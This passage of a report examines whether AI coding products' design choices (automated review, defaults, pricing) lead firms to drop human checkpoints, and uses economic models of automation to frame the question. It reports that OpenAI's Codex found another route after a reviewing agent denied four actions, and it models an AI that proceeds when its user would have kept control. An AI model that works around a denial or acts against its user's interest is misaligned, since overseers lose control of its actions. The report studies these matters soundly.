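# Do AI developers' product design choices steer firms toward replacing human oversight?

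## What developers choose and what counts as a human checkpoint

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) put similar models into very different products. A Copilot-style tool, named after GitHub's coding assistant, proposes work such as a line of code or a draft reply, and a person accepts, edits or rejects each proposal as the work proceeds. An agent carries out a multi-step task by taking actions itself, such as editing files, running programs or sending messages, with little direction along the way. Products also differ in autonomy, meaning how much they do and decide without asking a person. Developers determine much of that through design, and they also choose the default settings, which apply unless the user or an administrator changes them.

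If a product makes it easy to hand over whole tasks, firms might shift from helping workers with AI to replacing them with it, and they might also lose the people who used to check the work. Programming already has products at every point of this range, so a small software change is a useful example.

### One change, four designs

Suppose an online shop's refund page rounds amounts wrongly and a programmer has to fix it. The shop keeps its code on GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and reviewing code. It requires a colleague to approve every pull request, a proposed change that others can read and reject before it joins the main code.

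With autocomplete, the programmer writes the fix and the tool suggests what to write next. Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code* describes an editor that shows suggestions as dimmed text at the cursor. The programmer can press Tab to accept a suggestion, Escape to dismiss it, or another key to accept only the next word.

Under per-action approval, an agent writes the fix but asks before each consequential step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers this as Manual mode in its coding agent, Claude Code, which then stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The drawback, which Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, is that users who must approve every file write and command can't start a large task and walk away.

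In automated review, a second AI system, instead of a person, allows or blocks an agent's actions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a fenced-off part of the computer, and needs permission to reach outside it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the sandbox and its limits stay the same when a reviewing agent takes over decisions on these permission requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of these and denied seven. Codex found another route after four of the denials, and only three cases reached a person.

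In the last design, described in GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the programmer assigns the refund bug to an agent that works in its own temporary environment. The agent makes its changes on a branch (a separate line of the code) and can return a finished pull request. The programmer can read the logs but doesn't have to watch. Two steps at the end involve a person. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that where a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who requested the change doesn't count, so someone else must give one. A person must also click to start the automated workflows that test the code, unless an administrator has set them to run without that click.

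| Design | Who writes the fix | What the programmer can stop | Human checkpoints that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Programmer, with suggestions | Any suggestion | Each suggestion; the colleague's approval |
| Per-action approval | Agent | Any action that triggers a prompt | Each prompt; the colleague's approval |
| Automated review | Agent | The session, if watching; any request that comes back | The few requests that reach a person; the colleague's approval |
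| Remote agent | Agent, out of sight | The finished change | The click that starts the workflows; the colleague's approval |

The remote agent interrupts the programmer least while it works, but a second person must approve the result. An agent can therefore work autonomously during a task while people keep control over the outcome.

### What makes a checkpoint real

A human checkpoint is a point in a process where a person must, or realistically can, review, change or stop the work before it takes effect. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) uses "checkpoint" more narrowly, for a pause at a set step however good the output looks. It uses "escalation" for cases where the agent itself decides to stop and ask. By these definitions, the colleague's approval is a checkpoint, and the three cases that reached a person at OpenAI are escalations. Both let a person intervene,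 but escalation happens only if the software detects that it needs help.

The word "realistically" is important to the definition. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for an overseer: an available action that would avert the harm, the knowledge of when and how to use it, the self-control to carry it out, and the wish to do so. A programmer facing the fortieth prompt of the afternoon can still reject the command but may have stopped reading. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and it suspects that many click by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish that because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts probably concern harmless commands. The 39% rejection rate for plans Claude presents is more informative. It suggests that people do push back when they see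 the whole job at once, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

A firm that removes a human checkpoint can still keep other forms of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce risk. It distinguishes correcting single outputs in real time from slower work on the whole system, such as retraining it. Automated review takes people out of most real-time decisions, but the developer's staff can still study the pattern of approvals and denials. The paper also warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people have responsibility but lack the power to prevent harm. European law requires that overseers of high-risk systems have this power, including the ability to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system (European Commission,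 *Article 14*).

### Automation, staff cuts and lost oversight are separate events

In augmentation, a person stays involved in a task and AI increases what that person can do. In automation, the person hands the task over to AI and no longer does it. Substitution happens when a firm uses AI in place of labour it would otherwise employ. Any of these can happen without the others or a loss of oversight, and oversight can be lost without any of them, though public debate often treats them all as the same thing.

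Take automation without staff cuts. GitHub suggests giving its cloud agent "nice to have" jobs that sit on the backlog, or jobs a team would never have started for lack of people. If the shop does this, the agent completes whole tasks and displaces no one, and a colleague still approves the results. (This is a vendor's description of how customers might use the product, so it establishes only that the case is possible.)

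A firm can cut staff without automating any task. Suppose the shop's six programmers use AI only for autocomplete and work faster with it. When one leaves, the owner decides that five are enough. The shop has then substituted AI for labour, even though it has handed no task to a machine and a second person still reads every change.

Finally, human oversight can shrink even when tasks and staffing stay the same. GitHub treats its coding agent like an outside contributor, so test workflows wait for a person to approve them. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a repository setting that removes this wait. In September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) went further by giving administrators the option, off by default, to count Copilot's approval toward the number a repository requires. If a repository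 requires one approval and this option is on, a change can satisfy the rule without a second person having read it.

### The levers a developer holds

A developer's most basic choice is which actions the product permits. OpenAI gives Codex separate settings for what the agent can access, when it must ask permission, and who answers its requests. A developer can therefore expand an agent's access and still have a person decide on requests to go beyond it, or remove that person without changing the agent's access. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, sort permission systems partly by whether the user, an AI guardrail or fixed code enforces the rules.

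Defaults matter because many people may never open the settings. The approval screen matters too, because it can offer users a way to stop approving commands themselves. When Claude Code asks permission to run a command in Manual mode, Anthropic includes the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode" wherever automated review is available. A user who only wanted to get past one prompt can choose that option and end most later prompts as well.

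Logs and undo functions determine what a person can still do after an agent has acted. Safin and Balta describe "write staging", in which the agent's work goes into a draft, such as a pull request, that someone or something must promote before it becomes final. They argue that reversibility depends on the action itself, not on who authorised it. For example, a payment may be impossible to recall even though a person approved it, and anyone may be able to undo an agent's unsupervised edit in a second.

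Price is the easiest of developers' design choices to overlook. When Anthropic made automated review the default on several subscription plans in August 2026, it also stopped charging those subscribers for the reviewing model's extra computation. In the economic model in *Delegation and Oversight* (Caro-Burnett, 2026), the provider sets a price together with a limit on the AI's autonomy and the richness of the interface through which users guide and supervise it. More autonomy doesn't have to mean less supervision. Caro-Burnett contrasts a hospital claims system that has logs, templates and permissions but requires human approval with a customer-service agent that settles routine cases alone and gives its users few controls.

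Organisations that deploy agents also make these choices. *PegasusAI Studio*, a 2026 paper on a platform for scientific computing, describes a team that chose its own configuration for existing coding agents. The agents can make edits inside a user's project folders without a confirmation prompt, but submitting a workflow always requires the user's approval, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The team has not moved any class of action to full autopilot. Because the deploying organisation decided how much autonomy the agents had, a study of only the vendors' defaults would have misjudged it.

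### Levels of autonomy

Researchers have ranked automation by degree for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, a 2026 proposal for grading the risk of agents, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, and says the levels of driving automation descend from it. For this report, the most useful scheme for AI agents is in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. It names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

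"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" uses a hypothetical agent to show that the level of autonomy is a design decision. The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level, and its task is to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The user's role changes with the level. An operator plans the research and gets suggested search terms and code completions. A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and findings but can't take over the work. An approver hears from the agent only when it needs something such as a login or confirmation of the report's format. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

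The example shows that capability doesn't dictate autonomy, since even a strong agent can be required to ask before every move. But it is a thought experiment, and it doesn't show how freely developers can choose once they have competitors and customers. Safin and Balta accept the distinction between capability and autonomy but add that a stronger model changes which levels of autonomy are workable, because a task that needs human approval under a weak model may be safe to delegate entirely to a better one.

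Measuring autonomy has the same difficulty. *Defining AI Agents*, a 2026 survey of criteria for agents, reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Feng and colleagues propose instead measuring the least user involvement an agent needs to reach a set score. This is closer to the idea of autonomy, but it still partly measures capability, because an agent built to run alone would get a lower autonomy level simply for failing the task.

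The levels also don't correspond neatly to checkpoints. Autocomplete fits the operator level, and the remote agent comes close to the approver level. But the levels describe the user's role, and in the refund example the rule requires a colleague's approval. Two products at the same level can differ in whether that colleague can still approve or reject the refund.

### The claim and its rivals

The argument that product design steers firms toward replacing human oversight has three links:

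1. Design changes how much work users delegate.
2. Delegation changes whom firms employ.
3. Either change can remove human checkpoints.

At the shop, a new default might lead the programmers to hand over more fixes. The owner might then leave a vacancy open, and the remaining staff might approve changes they have no time to read. Any of these steps might not happen. For example, the shop might use the extra capacity to fix more bugs with the same people. But a default that sends prompts to an AI reviewer removes human checkpoints immediately, before anyone has delegated more or lost a job.

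One rival explanation is that improvements in AI models drive both how developers design products and how customers use them. As models make fewer mistakes, developers drop approval steps and customers hand over more work, so the design only reflects what has become safe enough. Safin and Balta give the example of a public body that used AI to sort and forward incoming documents. At first, an expert confirmed every dispatch. As accuracy improved, the designers removed that checkpoint and sent only low-confidence cases to a person.

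The other possible explanation is that customers want autonomy and developers follow. In Caro-Burnett's model, the provider offers more autonomy to users who are more willing to delegate, although greater AI precision can also raise the autonomy on offer, which fits the capability explanation. Anthropic's figures give the demand explanation some support. When the company announced its new default, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions were already starting in a mode that bypasses permission checks. But demand is partly a response to design. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who, frustrated by frequent prompts, switch to full access or write rules that let almost anything through. These users dislike the prompts they were getting, but it is much less clear whether they would refuse a better-placed checkpoint.

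Usage trends don't easily show which explanation is right. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of uninterrupted work time in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that capability wasn't the only cause. That seems right, but growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product would each produce the same smooth growth.

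Better evidence would hold the model fixed and vary the design, ideally by assigning users to designs at random. The next best option is to study a staggered rollout. Anthropic's new default reached individual and Team plans in August 2026 while Enterprise customers still had to opt in, so one could compare how delegation changed in each group. If delegation jumped only where the default changed, a better model available to both groups could not explain the difference. The comparison would still have to account for selection effects, which are differences that arise because different people or tasks entered the groups. It would also be hard to separate the effect of the default from that of the price, because the reviewing model became free for the same plans within a week of the switch.

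If customer demand determines how much autonomy people give these products, those who prefer to approve each action should switch back after a default changes, and those who want autonomy should already have turned it on. If most people instead stay with the new default, design has a separate effect. This evidence would not test the second and third links. Testing those would require hiring and payroll records from similar firms that use differently designed products, along with records of who approved each piece of work before and after the change.

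## Economic theory: why innovation may favour replacing workers

Developers decide how much autonomy to build into a product partly by what they expect to earn from it. The theory of directed technical change, which economists have worked on since the 1960s, describes how profit incentives determine which kinds of technology people invent. It can explain why a developer might prefer a product that replaces workers to one that helps them. It explains much less about human checkpoints, because it is a theory about the demand for labour.

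### How profit directs invention

The version most economists start from is Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*. Suppose an economy has two groups of workers, graduates and non-graduates, and each machine is useful to only one group. An inventor earns more from a machine if the goods it helps to make fetch a high price, and also if many people can use it. Comparing the two groups gives:

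relative profit = (relative price of their goods)^(1/β) × relative number of workers

Here β is the share of the income from making the goods that goes to workers rather than machines. The price term, called the price effect, draws inventors towards the scarce group, whose goods are expensive. The other term, called the market-size effect, draws them towards the abundant group.

Which effect wins depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, a measure of how easily one group's work replaces the other's. If both groups start with equally good technology and their goods matter equally to buyers, the formula reduces to:

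relative profit = (relative number of workers)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose there are twice as many graduates as non-graduates. Market size alone would make inventing for graduates twice as profitable. With an elasticity of 2, the lower price of graduates' goods multiplies that by 0.71, so the relative profit is 1.41 and inventors still favour graduates. With an elasticity of 0.5, buyers can't easily switch to graduates' goods, so the price falls much further and the multiplier is 0.25. The relative profit is then 0.5, so inventors earn twice as much by designing for the scarcer non-graduates.

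A tool that makes a group of workers more productive can still lower their relative pay. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) uses a formula in which, if the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 0.5, a tool that doubles what every worker can do halves wages relative to the return on capital. This happens because the economy then has plenty of labour but too little capital to go with it. Korinek and Stiglitz suspect that ride-sharing apps had a similar effect, since drivers spent less time looking for passengers and could supply more rides. A Copilot-style tool therefore doesn't necessarily favour workers just because they use it.

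### Machines that take over tasks

In Acemoglu's 2002 model, every machine is used by a worker, so nothing in it corresponds to an agent that does a job in a person's place. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, treat this as a serious defect. They argue that demand for labour never falls if technology only makes capital more productive, and falls only under unrealistic assumptions if technology only makes labour more productive. Economists could therefore hardly use such models to detect replacement.

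Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) instead divides production into tasks that either people or machines can perform. A firm automates a task if a machine is able to do it and does it more cheaply:

cost of the machine ÷ machine's output < wage ÷ worker's output

Suppose the online shop with the faulty refund page also employs a clerk to check refund claims. The clerk costs €2.00 per claim and an agent would cost €1.90, so the shop gives the task to the agent. The clerk loses that work, which is the displacement effect. The shop also saves ten cents a claim, so it might lower its prices, sell more and hire people for other tasks. Economists call this the productivity effect. New tasks can also create work for people, for example if the shop needs someone to settle disputes about the agent's decisions. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*,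 call this the reinstatement effect.

The clerk loses the same work whether the agent costs €1.90 or €0.20, but the cheaper agent saves the shop eighteen times as much. An agent that is barely cheaper than the clerk still displaces the clerk, and it creates almost no savings to pay for other jobs. This is why Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that "brilliant" automation technologies are not the ones that threaten workers.

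The displacement effect can be large even when automation is efficient. Korinek and Stiglitz use a small version of the task model in which output equals:

(K/A)^A × (L/(1 − A))^(1 − A)

Suppose an economy has capital K = 0.6 and labour L = 0.4, and machines perform a fraction A of tasks. A is also the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Output reaches its maximum of 1 when A = 0.6, and a competitive market reaches that point without intervention. Stopping at A = 0.5 would reduce output by about 2% but raise workers' total income from 0.40 to 0.49, a gain of more than a fifth. Workers would therefore have good reason to want less automation unless someone compensated them, even though nobody in this example has made a mistake or faced a bad incentive.

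### Which technologies help workers?

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) apply these ideas to AI most directly, in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five categories, mostly with examples from an electrician's work.

| Category | Example | Effect on human expertise | Pro-worker? |
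|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Makes it more useful, but extra output may lower prices | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Same as above | Ambiguous |
| Automating | A robot installs the cable | Makes existing expertise obsolete | No |
| Task-creating | Fibre optics and Ethernet need specialist installers | Creates demand for new expertise | Yes |
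| Expertise-levelling | An oximeter lets a technician measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Helps newcomers, may devalue incumbents' expertise | Ambiguous |

This test is much stricter than the distinction between augmentation and automation. Autocomplete for programmers is labour-augmenting, which is an ambiguous category, and it is also expertise-levelling if it lets beginners do experts' work. Acemoglu and colleagues say that most real products combine several categories.

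They illustrate the role of design with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The first directs an untrained person through every inspection and repair. The second analyses data and photographs and recommends tests to a trained mechanic, who still has to diagnose the fault. The third helps mechanics learn to maintain spacecraft, a field with almost no existing workers to displace. All three keep a human on the job, but the person using the first is there to follow instructions, and probably couldn't tell if one was wrong. That person would provide poor oversight, even though the airline had automated none of the physical work.

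Gans, an economist who responded to the paper in a 2026 blog post, thinks its definition contradicts itself. Expertise is well paid partly because it is scarce, so a technology that expands many workers' capabilities tends to make their expertise less valuable. Universal education made literacy less valuable for people who could already read and write, but nobody calls education anti-worker. Gans also argues that economists can't reliably predict how a tool will affect workers. For example, an AI teaching aid might make good teachers more effective, or it might let more people teach.

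The education comparison shows that "pro-worker" is a misleading label for a test of whether particular skills keep their market value. Acemoglu and colleagues partly concede this in discussing ride-hailing. Drivers' average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the economy-wide average between 2000 and 2018, but the apps also opened the occupation to far more people, so whether this helped workers depends on which workers one counts.

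Acemoglu and colleagues' own examples also support Gans on prediction. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant that guides custodial workers through cleaning jobs and checks the results by computer vision. Amazon Flex is an app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two differ little in technology and say the difference is one of intention. They can't say whether employers will eventually use the cleaning assistant for surveillance too. If the technology is that similar, examining a product's AI won't show what happens to the people who use it. But its permissions and reporting settings do show who can overrule whom on the day it ships, though this is a more modest prediction than one about wages.

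### Why buyers might automate too much

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that markets undersupply pro-worker AI. They consider the incentives of firms that buy AI separately from those of firms that develop it. For buyers, the cost rule in the task model leads to two distortions.

Tax is the simpler one. The US tax code, they say, burdens hiring people much more heavily than investing in algorithms. Suppose €0.20 of the clerk's €2.00 is tax and the agent's €1.90 is untaxed. The shop saves €0.10 by automating. But the tax was only a transfer to the government, so society spends €1.90 to replace labour that cost €1.80.

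The other distortion comes from rents, meaning pay above what workers could earn elsewhere. Leaving tax aside, if the clerk earns €2.00 per claim for knowledge that only this shop needs, but could earn only €1.50 in another job, the shop still saves ten cents by using the agent. Society, however, spends €1.90 to free labour worth €1.50, and the clerk bears the loss. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks with high rents and that workers' earnings suffer. They add that managers in conflict with a union may want machines in order to weaken it.

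Korinek and Stiglitz derive a similar result in a model without machines, where a firm chooses how specialised its production is. Specialisation raises output, but it also makes workers harder to replace, so they can demand higher wages. The firm stops specialising once the extra output no longer covers the extra wages, even though those wages are only a transfer from the firm to its staff. It therefore chooses a less productive process to keep its workers easier to replace.

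### Why developers might build for automation

A developer's first incentive is to make what buyers want. If buyers prefer automation because of taxes or rents, developers will supply it. This is the economic version of the rival explanation, that customer demand drives design. Most of the theory of directed technical change also has inventors responding to profit opportunities.

Design can have a separate influence only if developers have their own reasons to favour automation, and Acemoglu and colleagues propose two. One is path dependence, the tendency of earlier choices to make similar choices cheaper later. They argue that leading AI firms already have the skills and sales channels for automation software, and that start-ups that build on their platforms or hope to sell to them also develop it.

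The second reason innovation may favour replacing workers is the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition includes both autonomy and the replacement of human work. Someone who expects to build such a system soon has little reason to spend years on a tool that makes electricians better at their jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues think that AGI is distant. They argue that AI is better as a collaborator than as an autonomous worker, because an automation tool must be nearly flawless while an adviser can be useful despite errors. That argument gets weaker as AI makes fewer errors, so their case for collaboration depends partly on how capable AI is.

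None of this persuades Gans, who wants economists to identify what the market misprices before they ask governments to promote one kind of technology. With fossil fuels it was pollution, but Gans finds it hard to connect the paper's AI policy proposals to any particular market failure. AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026), a commentary from a free-market think tank, takes up this argument and adds that cash machines didn't eliminate bank tellers. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers to customer service.

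The cash machine is a poor counterexample to the task model, which allows for the productivity effect to outweigh displacement, as it did in this case. It does show why forecasting jobs from a machine's function is risky. Gans's question about market failure is fair, but it has an answer where buyers are concerned. Rents give firms a reason to automate even when this lowers total output, and the tax system can too. The arguments from path dependence and the AGI goal are less secure. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that no authoritative estimates exist of how much AI investment goes into automation, and they rely on anecdotal evidence. Their claim also varies in strength between versions. In the abstract of the edition from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, they write that market failures lead to "systematic underinvestment", but in the abstract of the working paper, *Building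 Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026), they write only that these "may lead to underinvestment". They also allow that pro-worker tools may be less profitable or not yet feasible. Firms plausibly have some incentive to automate too much, but whether AI developers add a large push of their own remains an open question.

### Steering technology or sharing the gains

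There may be reason to change the direction of invention even when the market is efficient. In the example where machines did 60% of tasks, the market was efficient, but workers would have gained from less automation. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) examine when to steer technology and when to redistribute income instead. Steering sacrifices some output to raise wages. Redistribution avoids that loss, but taxes and benefits have their own costs. Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering is worth more where social safety nets are less efficient.

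The benefits of steering also depend on the value of labour. They increase as technology starts to devalue labour, but past a critical threshold they decline, and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. Intuitively, a tool that makes workers more productive does little for their incomes if what they produce sells for almost nothing. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that past that threshold, steering should focus on human well-being instead of productivity.

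*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) starts from assumptions more favourable to redistribution. It divides workers into those whom AI complements and those for whom it substitutes. The second group's wages fall in absolute terms as the economy grows, but total income rises, so a tax on the first group can fund a subsidy that leaves both groups better off than before. The model assumes competitive markets and a fixed supply of labour, so the tax doesn't discourage work. Because redistribution doesn't reduce output in this model, there is no reason to give up output to steer technology. Real taxes do change how much people work, which is why the efficiency of the safety net matters so much in Korinek and Stiglitz's argument.

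Redistribution can replace a worker's lost income, but not their judgement about whether a refund, a diagnosis or a change to a program is correct. The comparison between steering and redistribution leaves out any value human checkpoints may have beyond the wages of the people who staff them.

### What the evidence supports

A single machine such as the tomato harvester can illustrate the theory, but testing it requires variation across many places or industries, and ageing provides some of that variation. As a population ages, fewer people are available for physical production work, wages for that work rise, and machines become cheaper than workers for more tasks. Axios' *The problem with automation* (2019) reports Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that an ageing population is a leading indicator of more automation. This fits the prediction that scarce labour encourages automation. But customer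 demand alone could also explain it, since firms that can't find staff want automation whatever developers prefer. The finding also can't show that firms automate too much.

Using US industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of employment over the three decades before their 2019 paper to faster displacement of workers, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement of workers through new tasks and slower productivity growth. They infer these effects from industry-level figures and don't directly observe firms automating tasks, so anything else that reduced labour's share of an industry's income could look like automation.

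Over the longer run, automation doesn't appear to have steadily replaced workers. Acemoglu and colleagues report that labour's share of value added in US manufacturing fell from 74% to 46% between 1981 and 2016, but labour's share of the whole economy had risen during the first eight decades of the twentieth century despite a great deal of automation. They attribute most of the difference to new tasks. More than six in ten workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that didn't exist in 1940. But new work doesn't necessarily go to the people machines displaced. After 1980, much of it appeared in professional, technical and managerial jobs, while automation was removing production and clerical ones.

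These studies support parts of the second link, from automation to employment. They cover robots, office computers and older machinery, and they don't compare products that differ only in design.

### When supervision takes time

A worker who uses AI has to give it instructions and check what it produces. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, make that time the main cost of using the tool. Their worker has a fixed budget of hours and divides it between doing tasks and supervising the AI, which performs tasks in a fixed mix. The worker adopts the tool if:

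tool's output per hour of supervision × its fit with the job > value of an hour of the worker's own work

Fit is the cosine of the angle between the tool's mix of tasks and the mix of tasks the worker most needs more of. Suppose an hour of a programmer's work alone is worth €60, and an hour of supervising an agent would be worth €100 if the fit were perfect. The programmer uses the agent if the fit is 0.8, because an hour of supervising is then worth €80, but works alone if the fit is 0.5 and that hour is worth only €50. The tasks the programmer most needs more of may not be the ones that take the most time. Someone who mostly writes code might gain more from help with documentation, if that is what holds up the work.

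When a tool is only just good enough to adopt, the worker uses it part of the time. As the tool's output accumulates, the tasks it can't do become scarcer and more valuable, so the worker returns to them. If the tool improves enough, the worker may go "all in" and spend the whole day supervising it. Koren and colleagues expect workers in flexible jobs, such as software and consulting, to adopt early and go all in more readily. In jobs with exact requirements, such as law, medicine and aviation, they expect a long period of partial use.

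Small improvements can have large effects on adoption when a tool is near the minimum useful capability. When a tool is 1% above that minimum, a worker will adopt it if the tool's mix of tasks lies within about 8 degrees of the ideal direction. At 4% above, the limit is about 16 degrees. Use of AI can therefore rise suddenly even if its quality improves gradually.

Koren and colleagues define capability as the amount of work a tool completes per unit of supervision. A developer can raise capability in this sense by training a better AI model or by removing half of the approval prompts from the existing one, and their equations treat the two changes identically. Their economic model therefore gives a clear mechanism for the first link, from design to delegation, but it also shows why usage data alone can't separate the effects of design from those of a better AI model.

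In this model, supervision is only a burden that workers must take on to produce output, and doing it carefully doesn't catch more errors. Koren and colleagues also leave out governance and conflicts of interest between workers and firms, so the worker maximises output. The theory therefore doesn't cover a programmer who approves changes unread to meet a deadline and leaves the employer to deal with the consequences.

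### Review as a task

The other models of labour demand also leave out oversight unless someone adds review to the list of tasks. The ordinary cost rule then applies to review, with awkward results. Models of a seller that offers a menu of autonomy levels include oversight without this addition.

In the earlier example, the clerk costs €2.00 per claim and the agent costs €1.90. If a person must review each of the agent's decisions for 50 cents, the total is €2.40 and the shop keeps the clerk. If an AI reviewer can check them for five cents each, the total is €1.95 and the shop replaces the clerk with the agent. In this case, removing the human checkpoint makes substitution profitable, so the third link comes before the second.

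With an agent that costs 20 cents, the shop could pay for human review and still save €1.30 a claim. Review would then be one of the new tasks that bring labour back. But the shop could save another 45 cents by giving the review to AI too. It has a financial reason to keep the human reviewer only if that person prevents at least 45 cents more in losses per claim than the AI reviewer would and the shop itself bears those losses. If customers bear them, the shop may drop human review even when it prevents losses far greater than its cost.

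## Models of sellers and buyers: how much autonomy is offered and when review is dropped

The shop in these examples used the agent as it was sold. The agent's developer had already chosen how much it could do alone, which controls to include and how to charge for it, with buyers like the shop in mind.

### A menu of autonomy levels

In Caro-Burnett's model, a provider sells a line of AI products that differ in price, autonomy and the richness of the interface for guiding and supervising the AI. Each product has an autonomy ceiling, the largest share of a task the user can delegate. Users differ in how much they gain from delegating work.

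A user who does the task personally gets a payoff of 1. Delegating it to an AI that makes no errors gives a payoff of x, which is always above 1 and which Caro-Burnett calls the user's readiness. It might be high because the user can specify the task precisely or has better things to do with the time. Real AIs make errors, so delegating the whole task is worth

x − 1/(kIθ)

Here θ is the AI's reliability on this task, I is the richness of the interface, and k is the precision that all the AIs share, roughly the quality of the underlying technology. Raising any of the three reduces the expected loss from errors.

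The model treats the AI as a player with its own payoff. The user knows x but not θ, the AI knows θ, and the provider knows neither. The provider publishes its menu, and the user picks a product. The AI then either declines the work or offers to proceed. If it offers to proceed, the user decides how much to delegate, up to the ceiling.

The AI's payoff is the value of the delegated work, or zero if it declines. It therefore offers to proceed whenever that value is at least zero, or θ ≥ 1/(kIx). The user gives up a payoff of 1 by delegating, so a user who could see θ would delegate only if θ ≥ 1/(kI(x − 1)). The user's cutoff is always higher. Between the two cutoffs is a disagreement region, where the AI proceeds although the user would have kept control. This happens without deception or malfunction, because the AI's payoff from declining is zero even when the user would have done the work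 better.

Take k = 1 and x = 2:

| Interface richness | AI offers to proceed if θ is at least | User would delegate if θ is at least | Disagreement region |
|---|---|---|---|
| I = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| I = 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 |

The richer interface halves the width of the region and shifts it to lower reliabilities. An AI with a reliability of 0.75 produces work worth 0.67 with the basic interface and 1.33 with the rich one, so the user now gains from delegating to it. But an AI with a reliability of 0.4, which would have declined with the basic interface, now offers to proceed and produces work worth 0.75, when the user would have done better alone.

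Users can't see an AI's reliability, θ, so they judge by the average of all the AIs that offer to proceed. Suppose reliability is uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 1. With the basic interface, every AI that offers is in the disagreement region, so the user delegates nothing. With the rich interface, which has better tools for guiding and supervising the AI, all the AIs offer and their work is worth about 1.08 on average. That is more than 1, so the user delegates as much as the product allows, even though the user would have refused a third of those AIs if their reliability had been visible.

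Better technology could do the same. Because both cutoffs depend on k and I only through k × I, doubling the technology's precision would move the cutoffs as far as doubling the interface's richness. As in Koren and colleagues' model, usage alone isn't enough to distinguish the two effects.

### Why autonomy and control tools rise together

Caro-Burnett's main result is that the most profitable menu gives users with higher readiness at least as much autonomy and at least as rich an interface as less ready users get. The least ready may get only a basic product that does no complex work alone, and the most ready may all share one product with full autonomy. The result holds if users with high readiness are at least as common as those with low readiness and the distribution of reliability meets a technical condition.

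In the model, the provider doesn't give skilled users a powerful agent with few controls, even though they might need less help, because users who delegate more work also gain more from having it done accurately. Caro-Burnett's own coding of 35 AI products shows a similar pattern, though it is partly a result of the scoring method.

The provider also has a commercial reason to limit autonomy, separate from safety. Suppose a keen user would pay $100 a month for a fully autonomous agent, a hesitant one would pay $40, and supplying it costs nothing. A provider with only this product earns the most by charging $100 and losing the hesitant user. Suppose it then adds a limited version that does part of the work, worth $45 to the keen user and $30 to the hesitant one. It can charge $30 for the limited version and $85 for the full one, and earn $115. Either version is worth $15 more to the keen user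 than its price, so that user has no reason to switch to the limited one. If the limited version did more, the keen user would switch unless the provider cut the price of the full version. Caro-Burnett notes that a provider may therefore limit autonomy even when more would be feasible and legal. The limits on a cheaper plan may look cautious but serve only to protect the price of the full version.

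Caro-Burnett also suggests changing what the AI is rewarded for. A hospital could reward a claims-review AI for referring claims that a human reviewer would handle better. If the reward fully reflected what the user gives up by delegating, the AI's cutoff would match the user's and the disagreement region would disappear. The AI would do less work and the user would be better off, with the same interface, ceiling and price.

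The model includes only the provider, the user and the AI. If an agent wrongly rejects a patient's claim, the patient's loss counts only as far as the law makes the provider pay for it, as part of the cost of offering autonomy. The model has no employer who might dismiss the user once the AI does the work, and no competing provider who might win customers by offering more autonomy. It counts both templates and approval steps as interface richness, so a richer interface doesn't necessarily mean more human review. It also doesn't distinguish an approval that someone considered from one that someone clicked through.

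### When a firm keeps the reviewer

Whether a person actually reviews the work is usually for the buyer to decide. A firm that looks only at its own costs keeps a reviewer if:

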